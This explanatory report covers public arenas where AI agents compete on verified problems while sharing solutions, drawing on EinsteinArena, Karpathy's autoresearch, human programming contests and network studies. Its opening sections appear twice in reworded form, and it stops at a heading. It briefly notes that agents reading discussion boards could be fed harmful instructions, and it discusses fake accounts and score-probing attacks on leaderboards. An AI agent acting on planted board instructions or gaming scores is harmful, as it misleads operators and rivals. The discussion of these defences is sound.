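# Shared arenas for AI agents: how competition and the exchange of help combine

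## What a shared arena for AI agents is

A shared arena for AI agents is a public setting where AI systems belonging to different people compete for the best score on a common problem and can also read, copy and extend each other's work. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that works through many steps on its own using tools such as a code runner. Several such arenas opened in the first half of 2026. They combine the scoreboard of programming contests with the open exchange of results in academic research. This combination is awkward because sharing results speeds up research but can also help a competitor finish ahead.

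In an episode from April 2026, AI agents both competed and helped one another. On EinsteinArena, a platform for unsolved mathematical problems, agents were trying to arrange 594 spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions so that all of them touch it and none overlap. The record was 593. Together AI, the company behind the platform, reports in its announcement, *EinsteinArena* (2026), that on 8 April an agent named alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement far better than its predecessors, though some spheres still overlapped slightly. Other agents refined it for hours, and first place kept changing hands. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the decisive step. An agent named KawaiiCorgi started from the published arrangement, replaced the official score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise,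 and noticed that the numbers describing the result were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them removed the overlap entirely. KawaiiCorgi finished first using a rival's construction, which was available to it only because the rival had submitted it. One agent reported the results on the problem's discussion board, and others replied.

### The parts of an arena

An arena needs a *problem* that is stated the same way for everyone. On EinsteinArena, each problem comes with a description, a fixed format for submissions and a note on whether higher or lower scores are better. The fixed format lets one agent load another's unfinished solution and continue working on it.

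The *verifier* is the program that checks a submission and scores it, replacing a human judge in the competition. It also lets agents use each other's solutions without relying on trust, since an agent that picks up a stranger's solution can run the verifier and know within minutes whether the claimed score is real. EinsteinArena publishes its verifiers so that agents can run them locally. A score is only as reliable as the verifier's checks, and agents submit solutions that test the limits of those checks. Bianchi and colleagues had to raise the sphere problem's arithmetic to 80 digits after launch because the verifier could no longer distinguish valid arrangements from invalid ones at ordinary precision.

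The *leaderboard* ranks participants by their best verified score, which creates rivalry and shows newcomers where to find the best starting material. EinsteinArena's leaderboard lists one solution per agent per problem, and a new leader has to beat the old one by a minimum margin that the organisers set for each problem. Without a margin, an agent could take the lead by copying the top entry and changing the last decimal place, but a wide margin would exclude the small, honest improvements that produce much of the progress.

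Agents cooperate mostly through *published solutions*, which are also what helps a competitor most. EinsteinArena shows every agent's best entry, but its database keeps a submission only if it improves on the agent's own record, so there is no record of a failed attempt unless the agent writes about it. Agents do this in the *discussion channel*, where they ask what others have tried, post constructions that do not yet work, and warn of numerical pitfalls.

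Finally, *accounts* give the leaderboard names to rank and give contributors credit. Each account has an *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent. One student, for example, ran the agent ClaudeExplorer on EinsteinArena, offering advice while the AI system Claude wrote the code. EinsteinArena does not ask who is behind an agent, so visitors to its leaderboard may never learn such details. Nor can they easily tell whether five accounts belong to five operators or to one operator with *fake identities*, several accounts that pass for independent participants. To limit this, the platform requires each agent to solve a small computing puzzle at registration. The server sends a random value, and the agent must find a number which, combined with that value and put through a standard scrambling function, gives an output beginning with *k* zero bits. That takes about 2^*k* tries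 on average. The work is trivial for one account but adds up for thousands, so the puzzle deters spam but would hardly stop somebody who wanted three accounts.

### The loop on one machine, and in the open

Much of the work inside an arena follows a loop that agents can also run outside one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, popularized and named the loop with *autoresearch* (2026), a small program for training a language model on a single graphics processor. The program has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and nobody changes it. The second holds the model and its training code, which the agent may change freely. The human writes the third, a page of plain instructions.

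The agent reads the code, guesses what might help, edits the file and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then checks a single number that measures how well the model predicts text held back from training (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the number has improved; otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night.

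VentureBeat reported one overnight run of 126 experiments that brought the number down from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a little under 3 per cent. In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time a larger model needed to reach a set standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80. About one change in 35 was worth keeping, and only those who read the log could learn from the rest.

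A participant in the project's online discussion worried that, with enough experiments, the agent would start to fit the quirks of the held-back text. This worry applies with more force to arenas. Picking the best of several hundred trials against one fixed test always brings in some luck, though in this case it is some reassurance that the 20 changes also helped a larger model. Other critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated tuning methods that large laboratories had used for years. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) records his answer that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. This difference is the important one for arenas because an agent can use a stranger's written note on why something failed, while a system that only varies settings at random cannot.

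Karpathy wanted the next version to be "asynchronously massively collaborative", with many agents behaving like a research community rather than one doctoral student. People soon built such versions. In one of them, *autoresearch@home*, an agent first reads the current best result from anyone in the project, then proposes a change and runs the experiment, according to Austin Baggio, one of its makers. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) calls the general pattern *open autoresearch*, in which the same loop runs in public and everyone can build on any improvement that passes the verifier.

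In a simple example, three agents are trying to lower a score that starts at 100. Agent A reaches 97 and publishes its solution. Agent B, which had reached 99 by a different route, switches to A's solution and improves it to 95. Agent C then improves B's new solution to 94. The *frontier* is the best verified solution so far, which later participants can start from. It has moved from 100 to 94 through the work of all three agents. The *lineage* of C's solution is the chain of earlier solutions it built on, which runs back through B's 95 and A's 97 to the start. B's original route is not in that chain. It might have been a dead end or might have led to 80, but no agent is exploring it after B's switch.

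*Disclosure* means making a solution, a partial result or a failed attempt visible to other participants. Even a short post saying that a certain family of coordinates did not work counts. *Convergence* is the narrowing of a group's search to one approach. In an early case, within days of Karpathy's release, the company Hyperspace AI ran his loop on a network of 35 agents that shared their successes. VentureBeat reported that one agent found a way of setting the model's starting values that reduced its error by 21 per cent, and that 23 others took up the idea within hours. The company's chief executive was promoting the experiment, so the figures deserve some caution. Taking up a good idea is only the start of convergence, which does harm if the agents stop trying anything else. Participants in open autoresearch need not follow the leader. Long and colleagues report that many in their competition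 kept separate branches going and borrowed from the frontier only what suited them.

### What publishing costs

The toy case also shows why an agent might prefer to keep its solution private. While A's solution is private, B has to get from 99 to below 97 unaided. Once A publishes, B starts level with A and needs only the minimum margin to overtake it. The group gains because the best score improves sooner and two agents now work from the better position, but A may well lose first place because it shared. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their platform, which rewards agents for beating each other's scores even though the sphere result depended on agents giving competitors useful information.

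The severity of the conflict depends on what the rules require agents to disclose. An agent that wants a place on EinsteinArena's leaderboard has to let others see its solution, but it does not have to explain how it found the solution or report its failed attempts. Because the verifier is public, the agent can also improve a solution privately and submit it only when the lead looks safe. Most decisions about disclosure are therefore about whether to share methods and failures, and when to submit solutions.

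Publishing can benefit the publisher too. In the sphere problem, alpha_omega_agents submitted further improvements after others had begun refining its construction. Organisers can also pay teams to disclose their work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a contest on game-like puzzles for AI that awards extra prizes partway through for the best open-source solutions; the first, worth $37,500, ran until 30 June. Without such a payment, a leading team has an obvious reason to wait until the end to publish.

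### Teams, open rivals and closed rivals

People use words such as "swarm" and "collaboration" for arrangements with quite different incentives. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who benefits when one agent's score goes up and who can see how it happened.

In a *team with one shared result*, every agent benefits from that result. *Athanor* (2026) describes a group of agents that research how to improve language models after their initial training. Before choosing its next job, each agent reads a common record of the measurements, notes and saved models that it and its teammates have produced. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), specialist agents work on different parts of a training procedure and pass measured results to each other through a shared lineage. Both systems resemble an arena in having many agents, a common log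 and an automatic score, but no agent loses anything when another succeeds, so none has a motive to withhold information.

This report is about *rivals who see each other's work*, meaning agents that have different operators and are ranked separately but share a common stock of solutions. EinsteinArena and ECDSA.Fail are both examples.

*Rivals who do not see each other's work* compete through results alone. Before EinsteinArena, research systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve set records on many of the same mathematical problems, each in its own run with a private evaluation. Two agents in a head-to-head test also compete this way if neither can read the other's code. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) pits Claude Code against OpenAI Codex, with identical instructions, budgets and starting code, on the task of matching transcripts of Quran recitation to verses. By the study's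 measure, the winning program made roughly a tenth of the errors of the hand-built one, which it replaced in a working application. This result supports the autoresearch loop but provides no evidence about sharing.

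## What a shared arena for AI agents is

A shared arena for AI agents is a public setting where AI systems belonging to different people compete for the best score on a common problem and can also read, copy and extend each other's work. An agent here is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that works through many steps on its own using tools such as a code runner. Several such arenas opened in the first half of 2026. They combine the scoreboard of programming contests with the open exchange of results in academic research. The combination is awkward because sharing results speeds up research but can also help a competitor finish ahead.

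In an episode from April 2026, AI agents both competed and helped each other. On EinsteinArena, a platform for unsolved mathematical problems, agents were trying to arrange 594 spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions so that all of them touched it and none overlapped. The record was 593. According to *EinsteinArena* (2026), the announcement from Together AI, the company behind the platform, an agent named alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement on 8 April that was far better than earlier ones, though some spheres still overlapped slightly. Other agents refined it for hours, and first place kept changing hands. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent named KawaiiCorgi started from the published arrangement, replaced the official score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise, and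 noticed that the numbers describing the result were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them removed the overlap entirely and gave KawaiiCorgi a perfect score. It could build on its rival's arrangement only because the rival had submitted it. One agent reported the results on the problem's discussion board, and others replied.

### The parts of an arena

An arena needs a *problem* that everybody states in the same way. On EinsteinArena, each problem has a description, a fixed format for submissions and a note on whether high or low scores are better. The fixed format lets one agent load another's half-finished solution and continue working on it.

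The *verifier* is the program that checks a submission and scores it. It replaces the judge for competitors, and it also reduces the need for trust when agents cooperate, because an agent that picks up a stranger's solution can run the verifier to check the claimed score. EinsteinArena's verifiers are public, so agents can run them on their own machines. A verifier guarantees only what it checks, and agents' submissions test the limits of those checks. Bianchi and colleagues had to raise the sphere problem's arithmetic to 80 digits after launch because ordinary precision was no longer enough to distinguish valid arrangements from invalid ones.

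The *leaderboard* ranks participants by their best verified score. Participants compete for the top places, and newcomers can use it to find the best work to start from. EinsteinArena's leaderboard lists one solution per agent per problem, and a new leader has to beat the old one by a minimum margin that the organisers set for each problem. Without a margin, an agent could copy the top entry, change the last decimal place and take the lead, but a wide margin would exclude small genuine improvements.

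Much of the cooperation happens through *published solutions*, which are also what most helps a competitor. EinsteinArena shows each agent's best entry, but its database does not store submissions that don't improve on the agent's own record, so a failed attempt leaves no record unless the agent describes it in the *discussion channel*. Agents use this channel to ask what others have tried, post constructions that do not yet work, and warn of numerical traps.

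The leaderboard ranks *accounts*, and contributors receive credit through them. Each account has an *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the agent. For example, Together AI describes the operator of ClaudeExplorer on EinsteinArena as a student who offered suggestions and advice while the AI system Claude wrote the code. Visitors to a leaderboard may never learn such things, since the organisers do not require operators to identify themselves. Nor can visitors easily tell whether five accounts belong to five operators or to one operator using *fake identities*, several accounts that pass for independent participants. To limit fake identities, the platform requires each agent to solve a small computing puzzle at registration. The server sends a random value, and the agent must find a number which, combined with that value and put through a standard scrambling function, gives an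 output beginning with *k* zero bits. This takes about 2^*k* tries on average. The computation is small for one account but adds up for thousands, so the puzzle deters spam but would hardly stop somebody who wanted three accounts.

### The loop on one machine, and in the open

Much of the work inside an arena follows a loop that can also run outside one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, popularized and named the loop in *autoresearch* (2026), a small program for training a language model on a single graphics processor. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and nobody edits it. The second contains the model and its training code, which the agent may change freely. The third is a page of plain instructions that the human writes.

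The agent reads the code, guesses what might help, edits the file and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then checks a single number, which measures how well the model predicts text held back from training (lower is better). The agent keeps the change if the number has improved, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

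VentureBeat reported that an overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the number from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3 per cent. In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. Applied together to a larger model, these changes cut the time needed to reach a set standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80. About one change in 35 was worth keeping, and only someone who read the log could learn from the rest.

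A participant in the project's online discussion worried that, with enough experiments, the agent would start to fit the quirks of the held-back text. This worry applies more strongly to arenas. When the best of several hundred trials is picked using one fixed test, luck tends to play some part in the result. The 20 changes also helped a larger model, which is some reassurance in this case. Other critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated tuning methods that large laboratories had used for years. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports his reply that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. This difference is the important one for arenas because an agent can use a stranger's written note on why something failed, unlike a system that only varies settings at random.

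Karpathy wanted the next version to be "asynchronously massively collaborative", with many agents behaving like a research community rather than one doctoral student. People quickly built such versions. Austin Baggio, one of the makers of *autoresearch@home*, says that each agent first reads the current best result, then proposes a change and runs the experiment. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern *open autoresearch*, in which the same loop runs in public and everyone can build on each improvement that passes the verifier.

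Suppose three agents are trying to lower a score that starts at 100. Agent A reaches 97 and publishes its solution. Agent B, which had reached 99 by a different route, drops its own version, starts from A's and reaches 95. Agent C then improves B's version to 94. Together, they have moved the *frontier*, the best verified solution so far, from which later participants can start, from 100 to 94. The *lineage* of C's solution, the chain of earlier solutions behind it, runs back through B's 95 and A's 97 to the start, but doesn't include B's original 99. That route may have been a dead end or may have led to 80, but no agent is exploring it after B's switch.

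*Disclosure* means making a solution, a partial result or a failed attempt visible to other participants. Even a short post saying that a certain family of coordinates leads nowhere counts. *Convergence* is the narrowing of a group's search to one approach. A possible early case came within days of Karpathy's release, when the company Hyperspace AI spread his loop over a network of 35 agents that shared their successes. VentureBeat reports that one agent found a way of setting the model's starting values that reduced its loss, the measure of its error, by 21 per cent, and that 23 others took up the idea within hours. The figures appear to come from the company itself and deserve some caution. Taking up a good idea is only the beginning of convergence, which does harm if the agents stop trying anything else. Long and colleagues report that participants in their open autoresearch competition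 often kept separate branches going and borrowed from the frontier only what suited them.

### What publishing costs

The toy case also shows why an agent might prefer not to share its solution. While A's solution is private, B has to get from 99 to below 97 unaided. Once A publishes, B starts level with A and needs only the minimum margin to overtake it. The group gains because two agents now work from the better solution, but A may well lose first place as a result. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their platform, which rewards agents for beating each other's scores even though the sphere result depended on agents giving competitors useful information.

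The severity of the conflict depends on what the rules require agents to disclose. An agent that wants to lead EinsteinArena's leaderboard has to let others see its solution, but it does not have to explain how it found the solution or what failed first. It can also choose when to submit, because a public verifier lets it improve a solution privately and wait until its lead looks safe.

Publishing can also benefit the agent that does it. In the sphere problem, alpha_omega_agents was among the agents that later improved on its construction, and it could read the other agents' refinements. Organisers can also pay for disclosure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a contest on game-like puzzles for AI that awards extra prizes partway through to the best open-source solutions. The first, worth $37,500, ran through 30 June. Without such prizes, a leading team has a reason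 to wait until the end of the contest to share its solution.

### Teams, open rivals and closed rivals

People use words such as "swarm" and "collaboration" for arrangements with quite different incentives. Asking who benefits when one agent's score goes up, and who can see how it happened, helps tell these arrangements apart.

In a *team with one shared result*, all the agents benefit from the same result. *Athanor* (2026) describes a group of agents that research how to improve language models after their initial training. Before deciding on its next step, each agent reads a common record of the measurements, notes and saved models that it and its teammates have produced. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes specialist agents that each work on part of a training procedure and pass measured results to each other through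 a shared lineage. Because the agents in each system are working towards one result, none has an obvious motive to withhold information. Otherwise both systems look much like an arena, with several agents, a common log and measured results.

*Rivals who see each other's work* have separate operators and rankings but share a pool of solutions. EinsteinArena and ECDSA.Fail are both examples, and only this arrangement is an arena in the full sense.

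*Rivals who do not see each other's work* compete only through results. Before EinsteinArena, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had set records on many of the same mathematical problems in privately evaluated runs. A head-to-head test of two agents also fits this description if neither can read the other's code. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenAI Codex on matching transcripts of Quran recitation to verses, giving both the same instructions, budget and starting code. The winning program did about ten times better on new data than the hand-built one it replaced. This result supports the autoresearch loop, but it isn't evidence about sharing among rivals.

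One arrangement can also contain another. In ECDSA.Fail, some participants ran a coordinator with several workers under it. Each such team cooperated internally while competing with everyone else. Evidence that a common log helps such a team would not show that publishing helps its competitors.

### Five months of 2026

Moltbook, a social network where agents have no common task, came first. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *The Digital Playground* (Pease) both date its launch to 28 January. Karpathy released autoresearch over the weekend of 7 and 8 March, and Hyperspace AI's agents were running their shared version that Sunday night. EinsteinArena opened on 19 March. On 30 May, Eigen Labs started ECDSA.Fail, in which people and agents compete to shrink a quantum circuit. Stack Overflow for Agents, a question-and-answer service, followed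 on 10 June.

Shared arenas are so new that much of the published evidence comes from the people who built them. In the talk *Einstein Arena*, Zou (2026), one of EinsteinArena's creators, credits the sphere record to collaboration and says no agent could have reached it alone. He may be right, but he offers no comparison with the same agents working separately with the same amount of computing. *MACC* (2026) proposes a testbed where experimenters could vary the incentives and what independently managed agents can see. Until such experiments are common, researchers have to use different kinds of evidence for different parts of the question.

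| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contests among people | What happens when competitors can read each other's solutions? | Whether agents respond in the same way |
| Records of open platforms | How did scores move, and who probably built on whom? | What the same agents would have done apart |
| Question-and-answer exchanges | Do agents ask for help, and do others give it? | Whether the help improves results |
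| Controlled comparisons | Does sharing beat isolation on an equal budget? | Whether the gain survives among rival operators |
| One closely recorded campaign | How does copying spread, step by step? | How typical the campaign is |
| Theory | Which payment and disclosure rules make publishing worthwhile? | Whether real agents act as the model assumes |
| Experiments with rival agents | Do agents withhold or mislead when a competitor would gain? | How often this happens in public arenas |

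## What contests among people showed about open solutions

People competed under rules much like EinsteinArena's long before AI agents did. MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, ran a week-long programming contest twice a year from 1999 to 2012, according to its *Coding in a Petri Dish*. Every entry was public, and anyone could change one line of a rival's program and resubmit it under their own name. The contest records show how people search for solutions when they can copy each other. In a later field experiment, researchers ran open and closed versions of one contest side by side, so they could also measure how much openness reduced effort.

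### Leaps and tweaks

The organisers chose problems that nobody could solve perfectly in a week, such as finding the shortest round trip through a long list of cities. Ned Gulley (2004), in *In Praise of Tweaking*, describes the rules from the organiser's side. A contestant submitted a program, and the server ran it on hidden test cases and computed a score, with lower scores better:

score = *k*₁ × *d* + *k*₂ × e^(*k*₃*t*)

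Here *d* is the length of the trip and *t* is the computing time. The organisers tuned the three constants for each contest, and the exponential term heavily penalised slow programs. The website then showed everyone the score, the code and the author's name, with a button for editing the code and submitting the new version.

A contestant could take first place without understanding most of the leading program. If that program listed the numbers from 1 to 10 one by one, for example, a contestant could replace the list with MATLAB's faster shorthand, "1:10". Gulley calls such a change a *tweak* and a new approach a *leap*. His plots of the best score over time show long, nearly flat stretches of tweaking, broken by rare steep drops when somebody found a better method. After each drop, many competitors turned to the new leading program and tightened its code. Unlike EinsteinArena, the contest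 set no minimum margin for taking the lead, so even deleting an unused variable could be enough.

Contestants who lost first place this way were often angry. Gulley writes that most people at first found tweaking distasteful or even parasitic, and that the discussion boards filled with arguments over who deserved credit and who was "just a tweaker". Tweaking was the most common complaint, but he thought it also kept people coming back, because an author who had lost the lead to a one-line change would work hard to retake it.

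Tweakers contributed more than their critics acknowledged. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of the contests. Only about 6 per cent of entries beat the current leader. Among those that did, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1, but the average leap gained about eleven times as much as the average tweak, so tweaks gained somewhat more in total. Leaps were also risky. Among entries that failed to take the lead, the most original tended to have the worst scores.

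Gulley's *Patterns of Innovation* (2001) claimed that no single person could have written the winning programs. The later analysis cannot prove this, but it does show that successful entries contained code first introduced by an average of 19 different contestants.

Copying also narrowed the search. Half of all entries were more than 90 per cent similar to the current leader, by a measure based on shared lines of code, and the variety of code fell as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that by the third day many people have polished the leading program, so a promising new method that nobody has polished will usually lose to it. Contestants may then drop the method before anyone learns how good it could become. From 2004 the organisers delayed copying by showing contestants no scores or rival code on the first day, only their own rank on the second, and everything from the third.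 But all code was visible by the end of every contest, so nobody can tell from the records what the same people would have achieved with private code.

MathWorks has since rebuilt the contest with AI agents. *Agent vs. Agent* describes players with names such as Innovator, Tweaker, Speed Demon and Analyst, each with one file that sets out its personality and another in which it keeps notes. Another agent, the Commentator, writes an excited report whenever the lead changes. The author says the arrangement works well and shows a plot of falling scores. The demonstration had no control, because nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison. The author also wrote the roles of tweaker and innovator into the agents' instructions, so the division between them is little evidence of how agents respond to open code. And one person ran all the agents, so no operator lost anything when another's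 agent took the lead.

### An open and a closed version of one contest

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, supplied the comparison that the MATLAB contests lacked. They worked with TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and 733 of its members signed up. They ranked these people by skill, split the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups. The groups had 244 or 245 members and were about equally skilled. Members did not know that the other groups had different rules.

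For two weeks, all three groups worked on the same problem from Harvard Medical School: writing a program that identifies the gene segments behind a large set of genetic sequences. An automatic test scored each submission for accuracy and speed. In the closed group, participants saw each other's scores and ranks but no code until the end, and contacting a competitor meant disqualification. In the open group, participants could see each other's submissions immediately. The third group worked under the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

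| | Closed | Open in second week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced participation and effort. About 19 per cent of the closed group submitted something, compared with 14 per cent of the open group. Participants in the closed group made about seven submissions each, and those in the open group made three. (The paper gives 3.9 for the open group, but its totals of 99 submissions from 33 people work out to 3 each.) In a survey that 60 per cent of participants answered, the closed group reported working 14.1 hours on average and the open group 10.0.

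Many participants in the open group spent their time reading other people's solutions. Of the 33 who submitted, 30 looked at about 34 solutions each, mostly in the first week. Their scores then rose together, close behind the best score so far, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently.

To measure variety, three experts with doctorates recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and the researchers counted each distinct combination as an approach. The open group tried 30 per cent fewer approaches than the closed group. This must be partly because it made so few submissions, as Boudreau and Lakhani concede. It tried more approaches per submission, but that would be expected if the first submissions bring in most of the new ideas. Better evidence of convergence is that two randomly drawn submissions had about a 15 per cent chance of using the same approach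 in the open group, compared with 10 per cent in the closed one.

The open group produced a far better winner with fewer than a third of the submissions. But only the upper part of the field gained, and the median participant did slightly worse than in the closed group. The group that opened halfway fell between the other two on entry, variety and best score, but had the highest median score.

The design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. The study tried each set of rules only once, and because the members of an open group influence each other, 33 participants count for much less than 33 separate observations. One excellent early submission could have improved everyone's results. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting open contests to produce better solutions in general, and regard the trade-off between effort and reuse as the more general finding.

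The prizes also differed. Each group had $1,000 a week. The top five shared all of it in the closed group but only $500 in the open group, where the rest went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. A participant who planned to win with original work therefore stood to earn half as much for the same rank, unless others borrowed from it. The fall in entry and effort may be a response to the smaller prize as well as to the exposure of code, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

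### How fast good solutions should spread

The open group converged early and still won, although research on communication networks suggests that it should have lost on some problems. Researchers call a network *efficient* if information can get from any member to any other in a few steps. A public leaderboard with open code is about as efficient as a network can be.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated groups searching for good solutions to a complex problem. The problem had many solutions that no small change could improve, some better than others. In each round, a simulated searcher copied its neighbours' best solution if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change and kept it if it helped. Efficient networks, which spread information quickly, improved faster at first, but slow networks found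 better solutions in the end. In an efficient network, everyone soon held the same solution and could not improve it with small changes. When information spread slowly, several parts of the group had time to develop different solutions before they heard about the best one.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) tested the idea with people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a hidden map for oil, and each player could see where a few neighbours had drilled and what they had earned. Efficient networks did better, even though the map had the features that were supposed to favour slow networks.

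One likely reason is how far a searcher can move in one step. Lazer and Friedman's searchers could only copy or make a small change. Mason and Watts's players could drill anywhere in any round, so a player who had copied a neighbour could easily move away again. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) fits this explanation. In its 16 data science competitions, participants improved their own solution in small steps or replaced it with somebody else's, and the groups with slow networks found better solutions every time. The experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of step size.

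How people copy also matters. In Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), slow networks outperformed efficient ones when members copied whoever had the highest payoff, but efficient networks did better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts. Copying the best member worked best on simple tasks, while following the majority in a small sample worked best on complex ones. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds a model in which members can also combine their perspectives to find solutions that none would have reached alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently. Groups that collaborated first and copied later did well in a fully connected network because they explored before they agreed.

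An arena combines an efficient network with a leaderboard that encourages everyone to copy the best member. In most of these studies, that is the worst combination for a problem with many peaks when the search moves in small steps. The danger is smaller if agents can rewrite a program from scratch, or keep their own version while they read the leader's. A two-week contest such as Boudreau and Lakhani's may end while fast copying still gives better results, particularly if somebody finds a strong approach early.

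### Luck on the leaderboard

A contest can leak information through its scores as well as through open code. Suppose a contest asks for yes-or-no predictions on 1,000 hidden cases, with both answers equally likely. A random submission will get about 500 right, but the best of 1,000 random submissions will get about 550. If the guesser then combines every submission that scored above 500, taking the majority answer on each case, the result will get roughly 700 right but do no better than chance on new cases.

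Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack and a defence. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden cases, the attack can inflate a score by on the order of √(*k*/*n*). Their mechanism, also called the Ladder, stores each contestant's best score. If a new submission beats it by more than a set step, the contestant sees the new score, rounded to the size of the step. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again, so they cannot tell a near miss from a very bad submission and have little information for building a vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error then stays on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The protection assumes one history per contestant. A new account has no best score yet, so it gets a real score for its first attempt, and an operator with many fake identities could collect the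 feedback that the Ladder withholds.

Human contestants seem to have done little damage of this kind. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform that shows a public ranking on one part of the hidden data and decides the winners on another. If contestants had fitted their programs to the public part, their scores should have dropped on the other, but the study found little evidence of a substantial drop. This is reassuring about people who are trying to build good models and can submit only a few times a day. It is weaker evidence about agents that run a hundred experiments overnight, and no evidence about participants who set out to exploit the scoring. The problem also depends on what the score measures. The spheres in an EinsteinArena arrangement either overlap or do not, so luck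 cannot make an invalid arrangement valid, though it may help an agent find a valid one.

### Which results depend on human motives

Repeated testing inflates scores for statistical reasons, so the effect applies to any participant. Lazer and Friedman's trap doesn't depend on human psychology either, since their searchers were a few lines of code. It should catch any agents that copy the leader and take small steps, whatever their reasons.

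The results on entry and effort may apply less directly to agents. MATLAB contestants competed for reputation and prizes such as a branded T-shirt, and Gulley kept the stakes low on purpose: "An enterprise held together by reputation is easily damaged by cash." He credits much of the contest's energy to irritation at being overtaken, which an agent that runs until its budget is gone may not feel. There is also little reason to expect an agent to work fewer hours because a rival can read its code, unless its instructions give it a stake in winning. But its operator may have a stake. Operators pay for computing and decide whether to enter, so the drop in participation that Boudreau and Lakhani found could reappear among them even if the agents are indifferent.

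Reputation affected copying too. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, found that MATLAB contestants borrowed more from people who had led before, even after controlling for the quality of the entry, and that this effect carried over from one contest to the next. An agent that can run the verifier needs to rely less on reputation, but it can still read the names on a leaderboard. Only experiments with agents can show whether it defers to the well-known ones.

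The same paper reports that contestants who mixed copying with their own work took the lead more often than those who did only one. This may be good advice for agents too, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because contestants who led had submitted about ten times as many entries as the rest, and the main analysis does not adjust for this. Anyone who submits more often tends to show a wider range of behaviour and also has more chances to win.

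## EinsteinArena: the record of an open platform for mathematics

Like the MATLAB contestants, an AI agent on EinsteinArena can take the leading solution, change it and submit the result under its own name. Bianchi and colleagues, who built the platform, have published its rules, the history of two problems and an analysis of what the agents discussed. These records show agents improving on each other's solutions, but not whether the same agents would have done worse working separately.

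### The rules and the reasons for them

The organisers took problems from a collection Google DeepMind had used to test AlphaEvolve, and chose ones that a program can score quickly and objectively. There were 15 problems in May 2026. For each problem, an agent submits a concrete object, such as a list of points, and the verifier computes a single number from it.

An agent starts by reading a page of instructions, which its operator can pass to it. It then solves the computing puzzle described earlier and receives a token, which works like a password for submitting solutions and posting messages. In his talk, Zou says the puzzle is meant to deter spam and also to keep people out by proving that the participant is an AI agent. It is poorly suited to keeping people out, since a person can solve it by running a few lines of code. The platform also has no form for submitting solutions by hand.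 Bianchi and colleagues argue that this helps the leaderboard reflect what agents can do, but a person can still tell an agent what to try.

The server checks each submission with a public verifier that agents can also run themselves. Unlike a contest with hidden test cases, EinsteinArena can publish its verifier without giving answers away, because its problems have no answer key. For the same reason, the lucky guessing that Blum and Hardt tried to prevent is mostly not a concern here.

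Each agent can hold only one leaderboard entry, so a busy agent can't fill the ranking with near-copies. The database also keeps each agent's earlier personal bests, so the organisers can reconstruct how it progressed. The minimum margin for taking first place differs between problems because their scores differ so much in scale. It has to be large enough that neither a trivial edit nor a difference in rounding between two computers can take first place.

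Each message on the discussion boards passes through a filter based on Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The filter does not check whether the mathematics is right. Bianchi and colleagues do not explain why they filter messages, but other people's agents read the boards and may act on the messages, so an unfiltered board would be an easy way to send them harmful instructions.

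### From 593 spheres to 594

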